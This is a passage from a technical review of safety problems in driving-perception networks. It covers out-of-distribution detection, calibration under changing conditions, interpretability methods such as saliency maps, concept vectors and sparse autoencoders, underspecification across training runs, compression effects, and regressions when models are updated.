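| PixOOD | No | 88.9 | 0.3 | 85.1 | 4.5 |
| Maximum softmax | No | 15.7 | 16.6 | 30.1 | 33.2 |
| Dropout sampling | No | 4.9 | 50.3 | 36.8 | 35.6 |
| Ensemble | No | 1.1 | 77.2 | 2.9 | 82.0 |

The best methods do not rely on softmax. RbA uses Mask2Former, which proposes regions and checks each against the known classes. RbA then flags pixels that do not fit any of those classes. PixOOD stores 1,000 typical feature vectors per class and flags an image patch if it does not fit any known class well.

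Older networks probably account for some of the weakness of the simple methods. Shoeb and colleagues tested simple scores on a segmentation network with a recent pretrained backbone, DINOv2. On LostAndFound, the entropy of the softmax output reached an AP of 36.9 per cent, while the largest raw score, which keeps the information that softmax discards, reached 60.2 per cent.

Training on pasted-in objects from everyday photographs, with a loss that rewards uncertain predictions on them, raised the AP to 85.4 per cent. It also lowered mIoU on the known classes by about two points. The pasted objects may resemble the obstacles in the benchmarks more than those a car will encounter, and Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how the choice of objects affects the result.

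A method with a high AP for pixels can still miss objects. UEM's score for whole obstacles, which balances those found against false alarms, was only 43.3 per cent on the obstacle track. The benchmark also excludes predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels. It sets the threshold for this score using the labels of the unknown objects, and a carmaker has few such labels.

Both benchmarks count only pixels on or near the road. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) tested a version of PixOOD with a smaller backbone on LostAndFound, with and without this restriction. AP was 87.5 per cent within the road area and 0.2 per cent over the full image. AP would fall somewhat just because unknown pixels make up a smaller share of the full image, but the false-alarm rate, which does not depend on that share, rose from 1.8 to 70.5 per cent.

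A car could also restrict its search to the road, but it would need another network to find the road first. If that network treated an unknown obstacle as part of the surroundings, the search would skip it.

Speed is now less of an obstacle. de Martino and colleagues raised PixOOD from about 4 to 75 frames per second on an embedded computer by moving its scoring step to the graphics processor and optimising the rest. That speed is for images 640 pixels wide, but the accuracy figures above are for images 2,048 pixels wide. On a railway dataset, reducing the width from 896 to 640 pixels lowered AP from 46.8 to 39.5 per cent.

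Object detectors can reject a whole image instead. Oksuz and colleagues averaged the uncertainty of the three most confident boxes and tested whether this average was higher for unfamiliar images. With a Faster R-CNN trained on driving images, a random unfamiliar image had a higher average than a random familiar one 97 per cent of the time. But the unfamiliar images contained no objects of the known classes. A street scene with three clearly visible cars and a sofa would probably pass the check, because the cars would determine the average.

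### Calibration when conditions change

A correction fitted in clear weather can lose some or nearly all of its benefit when the weather changes. For Deformable DETR, isotonic regression kept most of its benefit in synthetic fog but much less under mixed corruptions. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, for three-dimensional detectors under corruption, corrected scores were nearly as badly calibrated as uncorrected ones. Corrections that also used an estimate of how typical the input was did better.

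Calibration also depends on the detector. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the ECE of several YOLO detectors did not exceed 0.03 in any weather, while that of the transformer DETR rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. YOLO's low ECE does not prove that its scores are reliable, because ECE does not measure missed objects and, as the one-pixel boxes showed, many low-scoring boxes can reduce a calibration error.

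For image classifiers, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that adding images of unrelated objects to the data used to fit the temperature improved calibration and gave the most consistent results across datasets. The added images did not have to resemble the original ones, and adding about a tenth as many images as the original set contained worked well. This finding may not carry over to segmentation and detection.

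Even with better confidence scores, choosing a threshold would remain a problem. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that changed conditions harm detectors mainly by making them miss objects, and that a threshold chosen once on familiar data does not guarantee any particular miss rate in the new conditions.

### What a planner could do with reliable scores

A planner with reliable probabilities could weigh a collision against unnecessary braking. Let $p$ be the probability that a pedestrian is in the car's path, and suppose braking would prevent the collision. Braking is the better choice when

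$$p\,C_{\text{collision}}>(1-p)\,C_{\text{braking}}$$

If a collision is 99 times as bad as unnecessary braking, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian, $p$, exceeds 0.01. If a half-hidden figure scores 0.005, but figures with that score are pedestrians 5 per cent of the time, the car would continue when it should brake. In practice the planner would not receive the score, because detectors usually discard boxes with scores far higher than this.

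Overconfidence also distorts the result when a system combines sensors. Suppose the camera gives a probability of 0.99 that the path is clear, while radar gives 0.90 that it is blocked. If the two err independently and both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, the combined odds that the path is clear are 99 × 1/9, or 11 to 1. But if the camera is right only 75 per cent of the time when it gives this score, the correct odds are 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, or 3 to 1 that the path is blocked.

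Willers and colleagues list other responses that depend on reliable confidence scores, such as an emergency manoeuvre or a handover to the driver. Without reliable scores, the planner has to use fixed thresholds and larger safety margins everywhere, or accept risks it cannot estimate. A separate check could at least warn the planner about missed objects. *LFA* (2026) describes a network trained to flag frames in which the detector has missed at least one. The car could slow down in response, but the flag does not indicate where the missed object is.

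Even when a warning about an unknown object is correct, choosing how the car should respond is difficult. An unknown-object score does not distinguish an animal, which may run in front of the car, from lost cargo, which usually stays where it is. Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how such warnings affect planning.

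## Internal workings that engineers cannot read

A well-calibrated confidence score gives the probability of an error but not its cause. An engineer investigating why a detector missed a pedestrian can print every pixel value, weight and intermediate result, but the weights and intermediate results have no documented meaning.

Abrecht and colleagues trace this problem to the learned features and to the many non-linear steps between features and output. In a hand-designed detector, a programmer decides what each value measures, such as the strength of vertical edges. A layer in a trained network may produce 256 values at each position, and nobody chose what any of them measures. Examining them one at a time often does not help. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) point out in *Driving the Wrong Way* that a single value can respond to several unrelated things because features overlap in superposition.

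The non-linear steps make it hard to divide responsibility among features. Suppose *a* measures evidence of legs, *b* measures evidence of a head, and a later value is max(0, *a* + *b* − 1). When *a* and *b* are both 1, the result is 1, and setting either to 0 reduces it to 0. Measured this way, each feature accounts for the whole result, so their shares add up to 200 per cent. With 256 features that can each be present or absent, there are about 10⁷⁷ combinations to consider.

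### What an engineer cannot find out about a missed pedestrian

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian holding an umbrella at dusk. The engineer would like to know which feature failed. The early layers may not have responded to the pedestrian's legs, or they may have responded but later layers gave more weight to something else.

The engineer also needs to find other scenes with the same fault, and would probably look for umbrellas and dusk. Willers and colleagues point out that people analyse a scene by its lighting, objects and behaviour, whereas a network works on pixel values, so the causes of its failures may not be intuitive. If the real trigger is a coat about as bright as the wall behind it, a search for umbrellas would miss most of the affected scenes.

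A repair is just as hard to confirm. If the engineer adds 500 pictures of people with umbrellas and retrains the network, the network may detect this pedestrian. But retraining can change every weight, so the engineer cannot tell from a correct result on the old image whether the fault is gone or now affects other scenes.

Willers and colleagues conclude that this opacity hinders established safety methods, including fault-tree analysis. To build a fault tree, an engineer starts with an unwanted event, such as a car not braking for a pedestrian, and divides it into causes until reaching basic events with known failure rates, such as a broken wire. For a network, the division stops at "the network misses the pedestrian". The engineer can enter a measured miss rate there, but it holds only for conditions like those of the test.

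Common-cause analysis, which looks for single causes that defeat several safeguards at once, has the same problem. Suppose a car has two detection networks that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss one pedestrian in a million. If a tenth of the first network's misses have a cause that also defeats the second, both miss about one pedestrian in 10,000. With conventional components, an engineer can check for a shared power supply or a shared piece of code. But two networks may both rely on a learned cue, such as visible legs, that appears in no design document.

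Developers of conventional software also trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and to tests of that code. In a network, no known group of weights corresponds to a requirement such as "detect pedestrians partly hidden by cars". Abrecht and colleagues note that the training data, loss and architecture only partly specify the network's function, and that most of its features and properties are also hard to analyse formally, so engineers must rely mostly on statistical tests of its output.

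### Heat maps for a pixel, region or box

Explanation methods try to recover some of this missing information from a finished network. The most common kind produces a heat map of the pixels that mattered for a prediction. An image classifier has one score to explain, but a segmentation network has millions, so the engineer first has to reduce the output to a single number. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, use the average probability of class *c* over a region *M* of image *x*:

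$$s_c(x,M)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}p_c(x)_i$$

The region can be the outline of a pedestrian or a single pixel. For a detector, the number can be a box's class score or one of its coordinates, such as the position of its left edge.

A gradient map shows how strongly this number would respond to a small change in each pixel value. Attackers use the same calculation to find the most damaging perturbation. Some variants, such as Grad-CAM, use the values in a late layer instead of the pixels, which gives a coarser map. An occlusion map takes more computation because the software covers one part of the image at a time, runs the network again and records how far the number falls. Sakib and colleagues divided images of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid, so each map needed 196 extra runs. With cells of the same size, a Cityscapes image would need 8,192 runs.

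A heat map shows where in the image the network found evidence but not what it recognised there. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) observes that heat maps for segmentation and detection typically resemble the predicted mask or box, so the map for a pedestrian would mostly show the pedestrian. Motzkus and Bernhard add that heat maps can hardly display properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or weather.

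Both kinds of map can also fail to show duplicate evidence. Suppose the output is *a* + *b*, capped at 1, where *a* is the evidence from legs and *b* the evidence from a head, so either is enough for a detection. When *a* and *b* are both 1, slightly changing either one or covering only one has no effect on the output. The maps would show no evidence, although the detection depends entirely on the two together.

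A missed pedestrian is even harder to explain because there is no detection box to analyze. The engineer can compute a saliency map for the low score at the pedestrian's position, but these maps show evidence that is present better than evidence that is missing.

### Concept vectors for body parts

Concept analysis starts from something people can name and checks whether the network represents it. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, applied it to body parts, which are useful for validating pedestrian detectors. The method takes images with the legs marked, for example, and the values $a_i$ that one layer produces at each position *i*. A simple model then predicts whether position *i* belongs to a leg:

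$$\hat m_i=\sigma(v\cdot a_i+b)$$

The function σ converts the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *v* and *b*, but not the network, until the predictions match the marked legs. The trained *v* is a concept vector, the direction in the layer's values that corresponds to "leg". The IoU between the predicted and marked areas measures how well the layer represents legs. The model has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn to recognise legs by itself, even from the raw image.

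Schwalbe tested two image classifiers and the detector Mask R-CNN on everyday photographs. An earlier version of the method had reached an IoU below 0.05 for body parts, a score that a model could match by marking the entire image, but better training settings solved this. Related parts, such as leg and foot, then had similar vectors, and Mask R-CNN represented body parts much better than the smaller classifiers.

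One vector per body part worked about equally well for people who appeared large and small in the image. This is useful for validation because, if legs that appeared small had needed a different vector, the network might have learned to recognise nearby and distant pedestrians separately, and tests on one group would be weaker evidence about the other.

A good concept vector shows that a layer contains information about legs, but not that later layers use it. Researchers can check whether they do by calculating how the output changes when the layer's values move along the vector. Concept vectors are also limited to concepts that someone thought to test, so they would not reveal an unexpected cue such as the brightness of the wall behind the pedestrian.

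### Splitting activations into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder does not need a list of concepts. It takes the vector *x* of values from one layer and converts it into a new vector *z*, usually a longer one, in which only a few entries are not zero. It then multiplies *z* by a matrix *D* to rebuild the original values. Training minimises the reconstruction error:

$$\lVert x-Dz\rVert_2^2$$

Each entry of *z* is a feature, and people guess its meaning from the images that activate it most strongly. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the resulting explanations as hypotheses that researchers need to test in controlled experiments. Motzkus and Bernhard say that it is generally not feasible to give every feature a clear meaning.

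In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a decomposition captures in three driving world models, which both predict a scene and choose driving actions. Their standard autoencoder had 4,096 features, 64 of which could be active at each image position. On average, it recovered 68 per cent of the variance in the models' internal values but only 44 per cent of the variance in how those values changed between consecutive observations. A new method that groups features and combines neighbouring positions raised these figures to 75 and 56 per cent. The feature that caused a failure could still be in the part that the decomposition leaves out.

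Individual features were also poor at locating objects. For each of four targets (cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights), the researchers chose the feature that located it best and scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and falsely marked areas. The average was 0.24 for the standard autoencoder and 0.35 for the new method. The reference outlines came from automatic labelling, so errors in them may have lowered the scores.

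Good reconstruction did not guarantee meaningful features either. Another type of autoencoder recovered 67 per cent of the variance, slightly less than the standard one, but its best features located the four targets with an average F1 of 0.34.

### Testing whether an explanation reflects the computation

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a heat map can look convincing without reflecting what a network has learned. The researchers replaced the weights of image classifiers with random values, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A map that explains what the network learned should change in both cases.

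Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the ReLU layers, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. The maps looked plausible because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines and needs no training.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) repeated the tests on object detectors and found that the outcome depended more on the detector than on the explanation method. The researchers scored by eye how much the maps changed when the detector's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 but only 1 on Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU layers, so Guided Backpropagation works like a plain gradient on it. The weight test used only 15 images, but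 the large difference suggests that developers should repeat the test on their own detector.

A map that passes these tests depends on the network's weights, but it may still mark the wrong pixels. Sakib and colleagues therefore covered the 20 per cent of a region's pixels that ranked highest on a map, and measured how far the network's average probability for that region fell. They tested three segmentation networks on everyday photographs. Occlusion maps were best at finding the pixels that affected the network's prediction, while gradient maps were faster to compute and changed less when the researchers slightly altered the image.

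This test favours occlusion maps because it covers pixels, as they do. When the researchers started with a blank image and restored the highest-ranked pixels, a gradient method did best. The fixed grid of the occlusion maps could also miss thin structures, which in a street scene might include a distant pedestrian's legs.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that the results of such tests depend on the size of the covered areas, what replaces them, and whether the tester measures confidence in the predicted class or the correct one. It also cites work by Zhang and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues, who found that imperceptible changes to an image can alter its heat map, so the explanation can be as brittle as the prediction.

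Researchers can change a sparse feature directly and observe the effect on the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) compares this with editing the image in a single-camera driving planner. The effects of the two kinds of change agreed only moderately. Some features that responded to visible changes in the scene did not clearly affect braking.

Tao and colleagues prevented two simulated collisions by changing one group of features in each. In one, they strengthened a group that responded to the rear of cars, and in the other, they removed a group that responded to the road and roadside. But the changes were 10.3 and 2.5 times as large as the original internal values, and they had searched for changes that worked on these scenes. Changes that large might alter the driving regardless of what the features represent, so these cases are weak evidence that the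 explanation was right.

### A fault exposed and an explanation that misled

Motzkus and Bernhard used sparse features to find and reduce a fault in GTRS, an end-to-end driving model that scores many possible paths and picks the best. The model has separate outputs for properties such as progress, collisions and staying on the drivable area. They estimated each feature's influence on these outputs from gradients, and checked the most influential features by setting each to its average value and measuring the change. One feature had a negative influence on several outputs, and two others were closely correlated with it.

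Switching off all three raised the overall driving score from 0.496 to 0.593. Adding the autoencoder had lowered the score, so the fairer comparison is with the original model, which scored 0.524. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972, and that for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875. The progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so part of the gain came from more cautious driving.

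The analysis located a harmful part of the model without retraining, but it did not establish what the three features represented, so an engineer would still not know which scenes had triggered the fault. GTRS also plans the driving, so the result does not show that the method would work as well on a separate perception network.

A simpler test revealed a fault in iPAD, another end-to-end model. Removing the input from its rear camera did not change its internal features. The model had apparently learned to ignore that camera, so a developer who assumed it helped detect vehicles behind the car would have been wrong.

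Concept vectors can misrepresent what a network has learned. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, tested whether the vectors rely on context, as segmentation networks and detectors do. They used seven networks, including the detectors YOLOv5 and DETR, and pasted objects onto new backgrounds.

The table shows by what percentage a concept vector's IoU on fields and roads was above or below its average on arbitrary backgrounds. The researchers either trained a single vector on all images or trained one per image and averaged them.

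| Concept | Field, single vector | Road, single vector | Field, averaged vectors | Road, averaged vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | +10.9 | −6.8 | +12.8 | −2.5 |
| Bus | +4.8 | −3.4 | +6.2 | −0.7 |
| Bicycle | +10.9 | +0.3 | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Person | +1.1 | −2.3 | +3.9 | +1.9 |

Even the vectors for cars and buses worked better on fields than on roads. For people, the effect was small, and on roads its direction depended on how the researchers computed the vector. Some road photographs may have contained unlabelled objects of the same class, but the researchers say labelling errors cannot fully explain the drops they found for urban objects.

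An engineer who tested only ordinary photographs could easily overrate such a vector. For sheep, the single vector's IoU was 17.5 per cent higher on the original photographs than on arbitrary backgrounds, perhaps partly because the pasted images looked unnatural. The engineer might conclude that the network recognises sheep reliably, when the vector had partly learned to recognise pasture, and so overlook a dangerous exception such as a sheep on a road.

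The remedy takes fairly little work. When Schwalbe and colleagues trained the vectors on images with random backgrounds, the vectors changed considerably and became more robust. One new background per image was enough to give useful results. If a vector still does badly on road scenes after this, the problem is probably in the network's own representation.

### Does safety require understanding the mechanism?

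Abrecht and colleagues treat opacity as a safety concern in its own right, because a safety argument should identify the sources of errors and show how developers have dealt with them. In her 2021 paper, Schwalbe goes further and calls quantitative insight into a network's internal representation mandatory for automated driving. The main argument for this view is that engineers who understand a network can predict how it will behave in cases they haven't tested. If they knew that a detector relied on visible legs to detect people, they could predict, before any test or accident revealed it, that the detector would miss people behind parked cars or in long coats.

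The opposing view is that enough testing and monitoring can justify an opaque component. ISO 21448 offers some support for this view because, as Abrecht and colleagues describe it, the standard requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to monitor the system in the field. Developers could in principle meet both requirements without being able to read the network. Abrecht and colleagues also note that safety standards require developers to understand a function's insufficiencies, but developers could learn when a network fails without learning why.

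Licensing authorities test how people drive without examining their brains, but perception networks differ from human drivers in two ways. Examiners already know a great deal about how people see. Also, a fault in a network is present in every car that uses the same version, whereas one driver's poor eyesight is not shared by other drivers.

The disagreement depends largely on how closely future driving will resemble the tests. If it resembles them closely, measured failure rates are good evidence and knowing the mechanism adds little, but those rates may no longer apply if conditions change. Monitoring can reveal a change only after cars have encountered it. It can also miss the most dangerous errors, because when a camera network fails to detect a pedestrian, there is no record of the failure unless another sensor or a person notices.

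A strict requirement to understand how a network works would probably rule out every current perception network, since the available methods explain only parts of the computation and sometimes mislead. These methods are more useful for deciding what to test. Motzkus and Bernhard, for example, used feature analysis to decide what to switch off, but their evidence of improvement came from the driving scores.

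Relying on tests alone takes a lot of work when developers update a network. In readable software, they can confine a repair to one function and retest the parts that depend on it. After retraining an opaque network, they cannot rule out a change anywhere in its behaviour, so earlier test results are no longer direct evidence of how the new version behaves.

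## Training choices that produce behaviour nobody specified

Engineers cannot read what a network has learned, but they choose its architecture, training images and loss. The training software draws the starting weights at random. Together these determine everything the network does, including much that is not covered by any requirement. For example, FlowNetC outputs false motion around striped patches, largely because its design has a narrow receptive field.

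### What the loss leaves out

The cross-entropy loss at a pixel, $-\log p_y$, depends only on the probability the network gives the true class *y*. Suppose a network gives a pedestrian's pixel a probability of 0.2 for "person" and 0.7 for "road", and a bus's pixel 0.2 for "bus" and 0.7 for "truck". The loss is 1.61 at both pixels, even though the first mistake could hide a person from the planner and the second still leaves a large vehicle in the map.

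Developers can multiply the loss at each pixel by a weight $w_y$ set for its true class. If the weight for "person" is 10 and all others are 1, the loss at the pedestrian's pixel rises to 16.1. But the weight depends only on the true class, so labelling a person as road still gives the same loss as labelling a person as rider.

Weights also cause false alarms. Suppose the network cannot tell some dark upright shapes apart, and a share *q* of their pixels belongs to people and the rest to posts. Training then lowers the average loss on these pixels:

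$$-\big[w\,q\log p+(1-q)\log(1-p)\big]$$

If a fraction *q* of similar-looking pixels show people and the rest show posts, and training gives the person pixels a weight of *w*, the loss is lowest when the network gives each pixel a person score of $p=wq/(wq+1-q)$. When *q* is 0.1 and *w* is 1, *p* is 0.1. The network then labels every 1,000 such pixels as posts, missing the 100 that show people. Raising *w* to 10 raises *p* to 0.53, so the network labels all 1,000 as people, wrongly in 900 cases. The score is also badly calibrated, because only 10 per cent of the pixels scored 0.53 show a person.

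Showing the network more images of pedestrians has a similar effect to raising the weight on the pedestrian class. A more precise remedy is to set a separate penalty for each pair of classes. *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Knoll and Liao, 2021) cites one such method, in which mistaking a car for a bus is penalised less than mistaking it for sky. Someone still has to decide how many false pedestrian detections are as bad as one missed pedestrian.

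### Metrics that take danger into account

Cheng and colleagues also proposed a way to judge a segmentation map by where its errors lie and how densely they cluster. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ignore errors outside a critical region, such as the lower middle of the image.
2. Ignore errors on the border of an object if the predicted class is the one on the other side of the border.
3. Slide square windows of different sizes over the remaining errors, and report the image as unsafe if the share of wrong pixels in any window reaches a limit.

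Cheng and colleagues showed only two example images, both from Cityscapes. The one with 86 per cent of its pixels correct was unsafe by their measure, while the one with 84 per cent correct was safe. Their smallest window was 20 × 20 pixels and the limit was one half, so an image is unsafe only if at least 200 pixels are wrong. A distant pedestrian 8 pixels wide and 24 tall could be missed completely without reaching the limit. Cheng and colleagues suggest elongated windows for thin objects. Their version also gives all wrong labels equal weight, so labelling a person as road counts the same as labelling a bus as truck.

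In *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving*, Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues (2021) count missed pedestrians instead of pixels and sort them into three zones by distance from the car. For a car travelling at up to 50 km/h, the first zone extends 12.5 metres ahead, the distance needed for emergency braking. The second extends 25 metres, enough for normal braking, and the third 50 metres. Missing a pedestrian in the first zone is the most serious error, because braking can no longer prevent a collision there. The researchers describe the zone shapes as placeholders and tried the method on only 50 synthetic images with 893 pedestrians.

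Both metrics assess a trained network, so developers can use them to reject it, but training still minimises the loss. Cheng and colleagues leave converting their metric into a loss to future work.

### Equal test scores, different networks

Even training with a perfect loss would not determine how the network behaves in every situation. Suppose every pedestrian in the training and test images has a visible head and legs. One network learns to rely on legs and another on heads, and both find every pedestrian in the test images. When a parked car hides people's legs, the first network misses them and the second finds them, and the reverse happens when umbrellas hide people's heads.

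*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. The procedure provides no basis for choosing between these networks, so which one the developers get depends on chance.

Underspecification differs from a structural failure, in which a misleading cue improves the test score. For example, a network that expects a pedestrian below every traffic light would score better if the test data contained the same pairing. All well-trained networks would then fail in the same way, and the remedy would be different data. Underspecified networks fail in different ways, so developers may be able to choose a better one without losing accuracy on the ordinary test.

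To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, which is the starting number for the software's random number generator. They then compared the networks on stress tests, which may examine one group of inputs separately, change the conditions or alter individual inputs in a controlled way. If all the networks lose about the same accuracy, the conditions are harder, but if their losses differ widely, the training procedure has left that behaviour open. The researchers found such differences in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, but they did not study perception for driving.

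### How much training runs differ

The choice of seed often makes little difference to segmentation scores on ordinary tests. *LUMA* (2026) compared segmentation networks and trained five of them with three seeds each. The standard deviation of mIoU across seeds averaged 0.11 points on Cityscapes and 0.49 on ADE20K. For object detection on Cityscapes, *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* reports a standard deviation of 0.82 points of mAP over five seeds. The five detectors trained with those seeds averaged 51.5 mAP individually and reached 54.3 as an ensemble. Averaging can help only if the networks' outputs differ, so these detectors disagreed to some extent despite their similar scores.

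Average performance can also be stable across training runs while performance on one class varies. *TREND* (2024) reports five training runs of a lidar detector on driving data, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points for vehicles but 0.93 for pedestrians.

Differences between runs can grow when the test data differ from the training data, as expected from underspecification. The clearest example comes from scans of bridges rather than driving. *Rethinking Cross-Sensor Domain Adaptation for Bridge Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports three runs of a network that labels these three-dimensional scans. Their mIoU was 63.0, 62.6 and 62.2 per cent on data from the original source, and 53.4, 53.1 and 50.0 per cent on data from a different sensor. Part of this spread is measurement noise, because the evaluation samples the scans at random, but repeated evaluations of one network typically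 varied by only about half a percentage point.

*Self-training via Metric Learning for Source-Free Domain Adaptation of Semantic Segmentation* (2022) compares methods that adapt a network from video-game images to Cityscapes street scenes. Over five random seeds, the standard deviation of mIoU ranged from 0.25 to 2.18 points, depending on the method. *Adversarial Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) reports results on a similar task with 100 labelled Cityscapes images. Choosing a different random set of 100 also changed mIoU, by up to 2.5 points when the other training images came from one synthetic dataset and by up to 3.4 points with another.

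Gairola and colleagues found much less variation, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5 percentage points across repeated runs, even for objects among atypical neighbours. However, some runs shared the first eight of twelve rounds of training, and the others started from the same pretrained backbone, so the networks had less opportunity to diverge.

A few training runs may find only a small fraction of the networks that score equally well. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) describes a search that takes less computation than repeated training. It randomly changes the weights of a trained network and keeps the versions whose average precision stays within 0.5 per cent of the original. In one image, four such versions of the detector YOLOv3 gave a person confidence scores ranging from about 0.01 to 0.82. This shows that detectors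 with similar average precision can disagree about a particular person, but not that ordinary training would produce those versions.

### Compressing the network for the car

Developers often change a network again after training so that it runs faster and needs less memory on the car's computer. Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits. In a simple form, it rounds each weight to a multiple of a step size *s*:

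$$\hat w=s\cdot\mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

If the weights lie between −1 and 1, an 8-bit version can use steps of 1/127, which round a weight of 0.05 to about 0.047. A 4-bit version with steps of 1/7 rounds the same weight to zero. Pruning removes weights, or whole groups of them, that seem to contribute little.

Quantizing a network to 8 bits usually reduces its average accuracy only slightly. *FrostNet* (2020) reports that three small segmentation networks lost an average of 0.65 points of mIoU on Cityscapes after ordinary fine-tuning, and that a modified training procedure avoided the loss. But mIoU is an average over 19 classes, so a drop of 0.65 points could mean that one class lost about 12 points and the others lost nothing.

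Severe compression seems to harm performance most on rare and difficult classes. *Training Bit Fully Convolutional Network for Fast Semantic Segmentation* (2016) reports that a low-bit network became worse on Cityscapes classes that were already weak, such as wall and train, while its results for sky and car hardly changed. But on PASCAL VOC, a 2-bit network did better than the full-precision one on sofas and bikes.

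In *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024), pruning an 8-bit segmentation network changed each class's IoU by less than 0.6 points. The network's only classes were road, road markings, vegetation, sky and "others", so the result does not show how pruning affected the segmentation of pedestrians.

How developers choose the rounding steps can matter more than the number of bits. *Channel-Wise and Token-Aware Post-Training Quantization for Visual State Space Duality* (2026) describes a 4-bit network that lost 2.7 points of mIoU on ADE20K with carefully chosen steps, while the other methods tested reduced mIoU to nearly zero. In example images, a simple method lost detections and broke up object outlines. Small objects are probably at particular risk, because a distant pedestrian often scores close to the detection threshold and a small rounding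 error can push the score below it. But the measurements above do not separate objects by size.

The gain in speed also depends on the hardware. On a desktop graphics processor, the 4-bit networks ran 1.34 to 1.42 times as fast as the originals, but one 8-bit version ran slightly slower than its original despite its lower precision.

Compression does not always reduce robustness. In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), average precision on corrupted data rose after pruning for 11 of 12 combinations of dataset, detector and class. The exception was a pedestrian detector, whose already very low score fell from 4.19 to 3.87 per cent. Retraining probably explains most of the improvement, because car detectors that the researchers retrained without pruning scored within 0.74 points of the pruned ones.

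### Updates that break what used to work

Suppose a detector finds 900 of 1,000 pedestrians in a test set and its successor finds 910. The new detector might have kept every earlier success, or it might miss 90 people whom the old one found:

| Pedestrians | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both detectors | 900 | 810 |
| Found only by the old detector | 0 | 90 |
| Found only by the new detector | 10 | 100 |
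| Missed by both detectors | 90 | 0 |

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate, which is the share of all test cases that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{NFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(\hat y_i^{\,\mathrm{new}}\ne y_i,\ \hat y_i^{\,\mathrm{old}}=y_i\big)$$

Here **1** equals one if both conditions hold and zero otherwise. In the best case, the rate is zero and the two detectors disagree about 1 per cent of pedestrians. In the worst case, the rate is 9 per cent and they disagree about 19 per cent. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the same range of disagreement for classifiers with accuracies of 90 and 91 per cent. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) notes that the amount of disagreement cannot be determined from accuracy alone. Robustness can also regress. *Robustness-Congruent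 Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to inputs on which the old network withstood an attack and the new one does not.

The negative flip rate comes from image classification. To apply it to dense prediction, developers have to decide what counts as a case. Counting pixels would let large areas of road outweigh a lost pedestrian. Counting objects requires an IoU threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a box whose IoU slips from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a regression although it has barely moved.

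Published results for dense tasks mostly give averages for classes or scenes, which can reveal only the larger regressions. *TREND* pretrains a lidar detector by having it forecast future scans. Compared with starting from random weights, this raised overall mAP from 57.3 to 58.7 and the vehicle score from 69.0 to 73.1, but lowered the pedestrian score from 43.3 to 42.0. A developer who looked only at the overall score could have approved a detector that was worse at finding pedestrians.

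*CooTest* (2024) reports a more favourable result for detectors that combine data from several vehicles. After they were retrained on difficult generated scenes, their accuracy on the original scenes rose by 3.1 per cent on average. Despite the higher average, they may have started missing objects in some scenes, and they still made some of the errors the retraining was meant to remove.

Training a model on its recent failures can damage its older abilities. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model that plans driving directly, not a separate perception network. After four rounds of training on its failures, its score on the targeted cases rose from 0.390 to 0.796, but its loss on the original tasks increased by 41.3 per cent. When half of the training data came from the original tasks, the targeted score was 0.767 and the loss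 increased by 4.3 per cent.

Developers can also train the new network to imitate the old one's predictions, though it may then learn the old one's mistakes too. Another option is to combine several new networks. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the weights of several new networks reduced negative flips as much as averaging their predictions did, while requiring only one network to be run.

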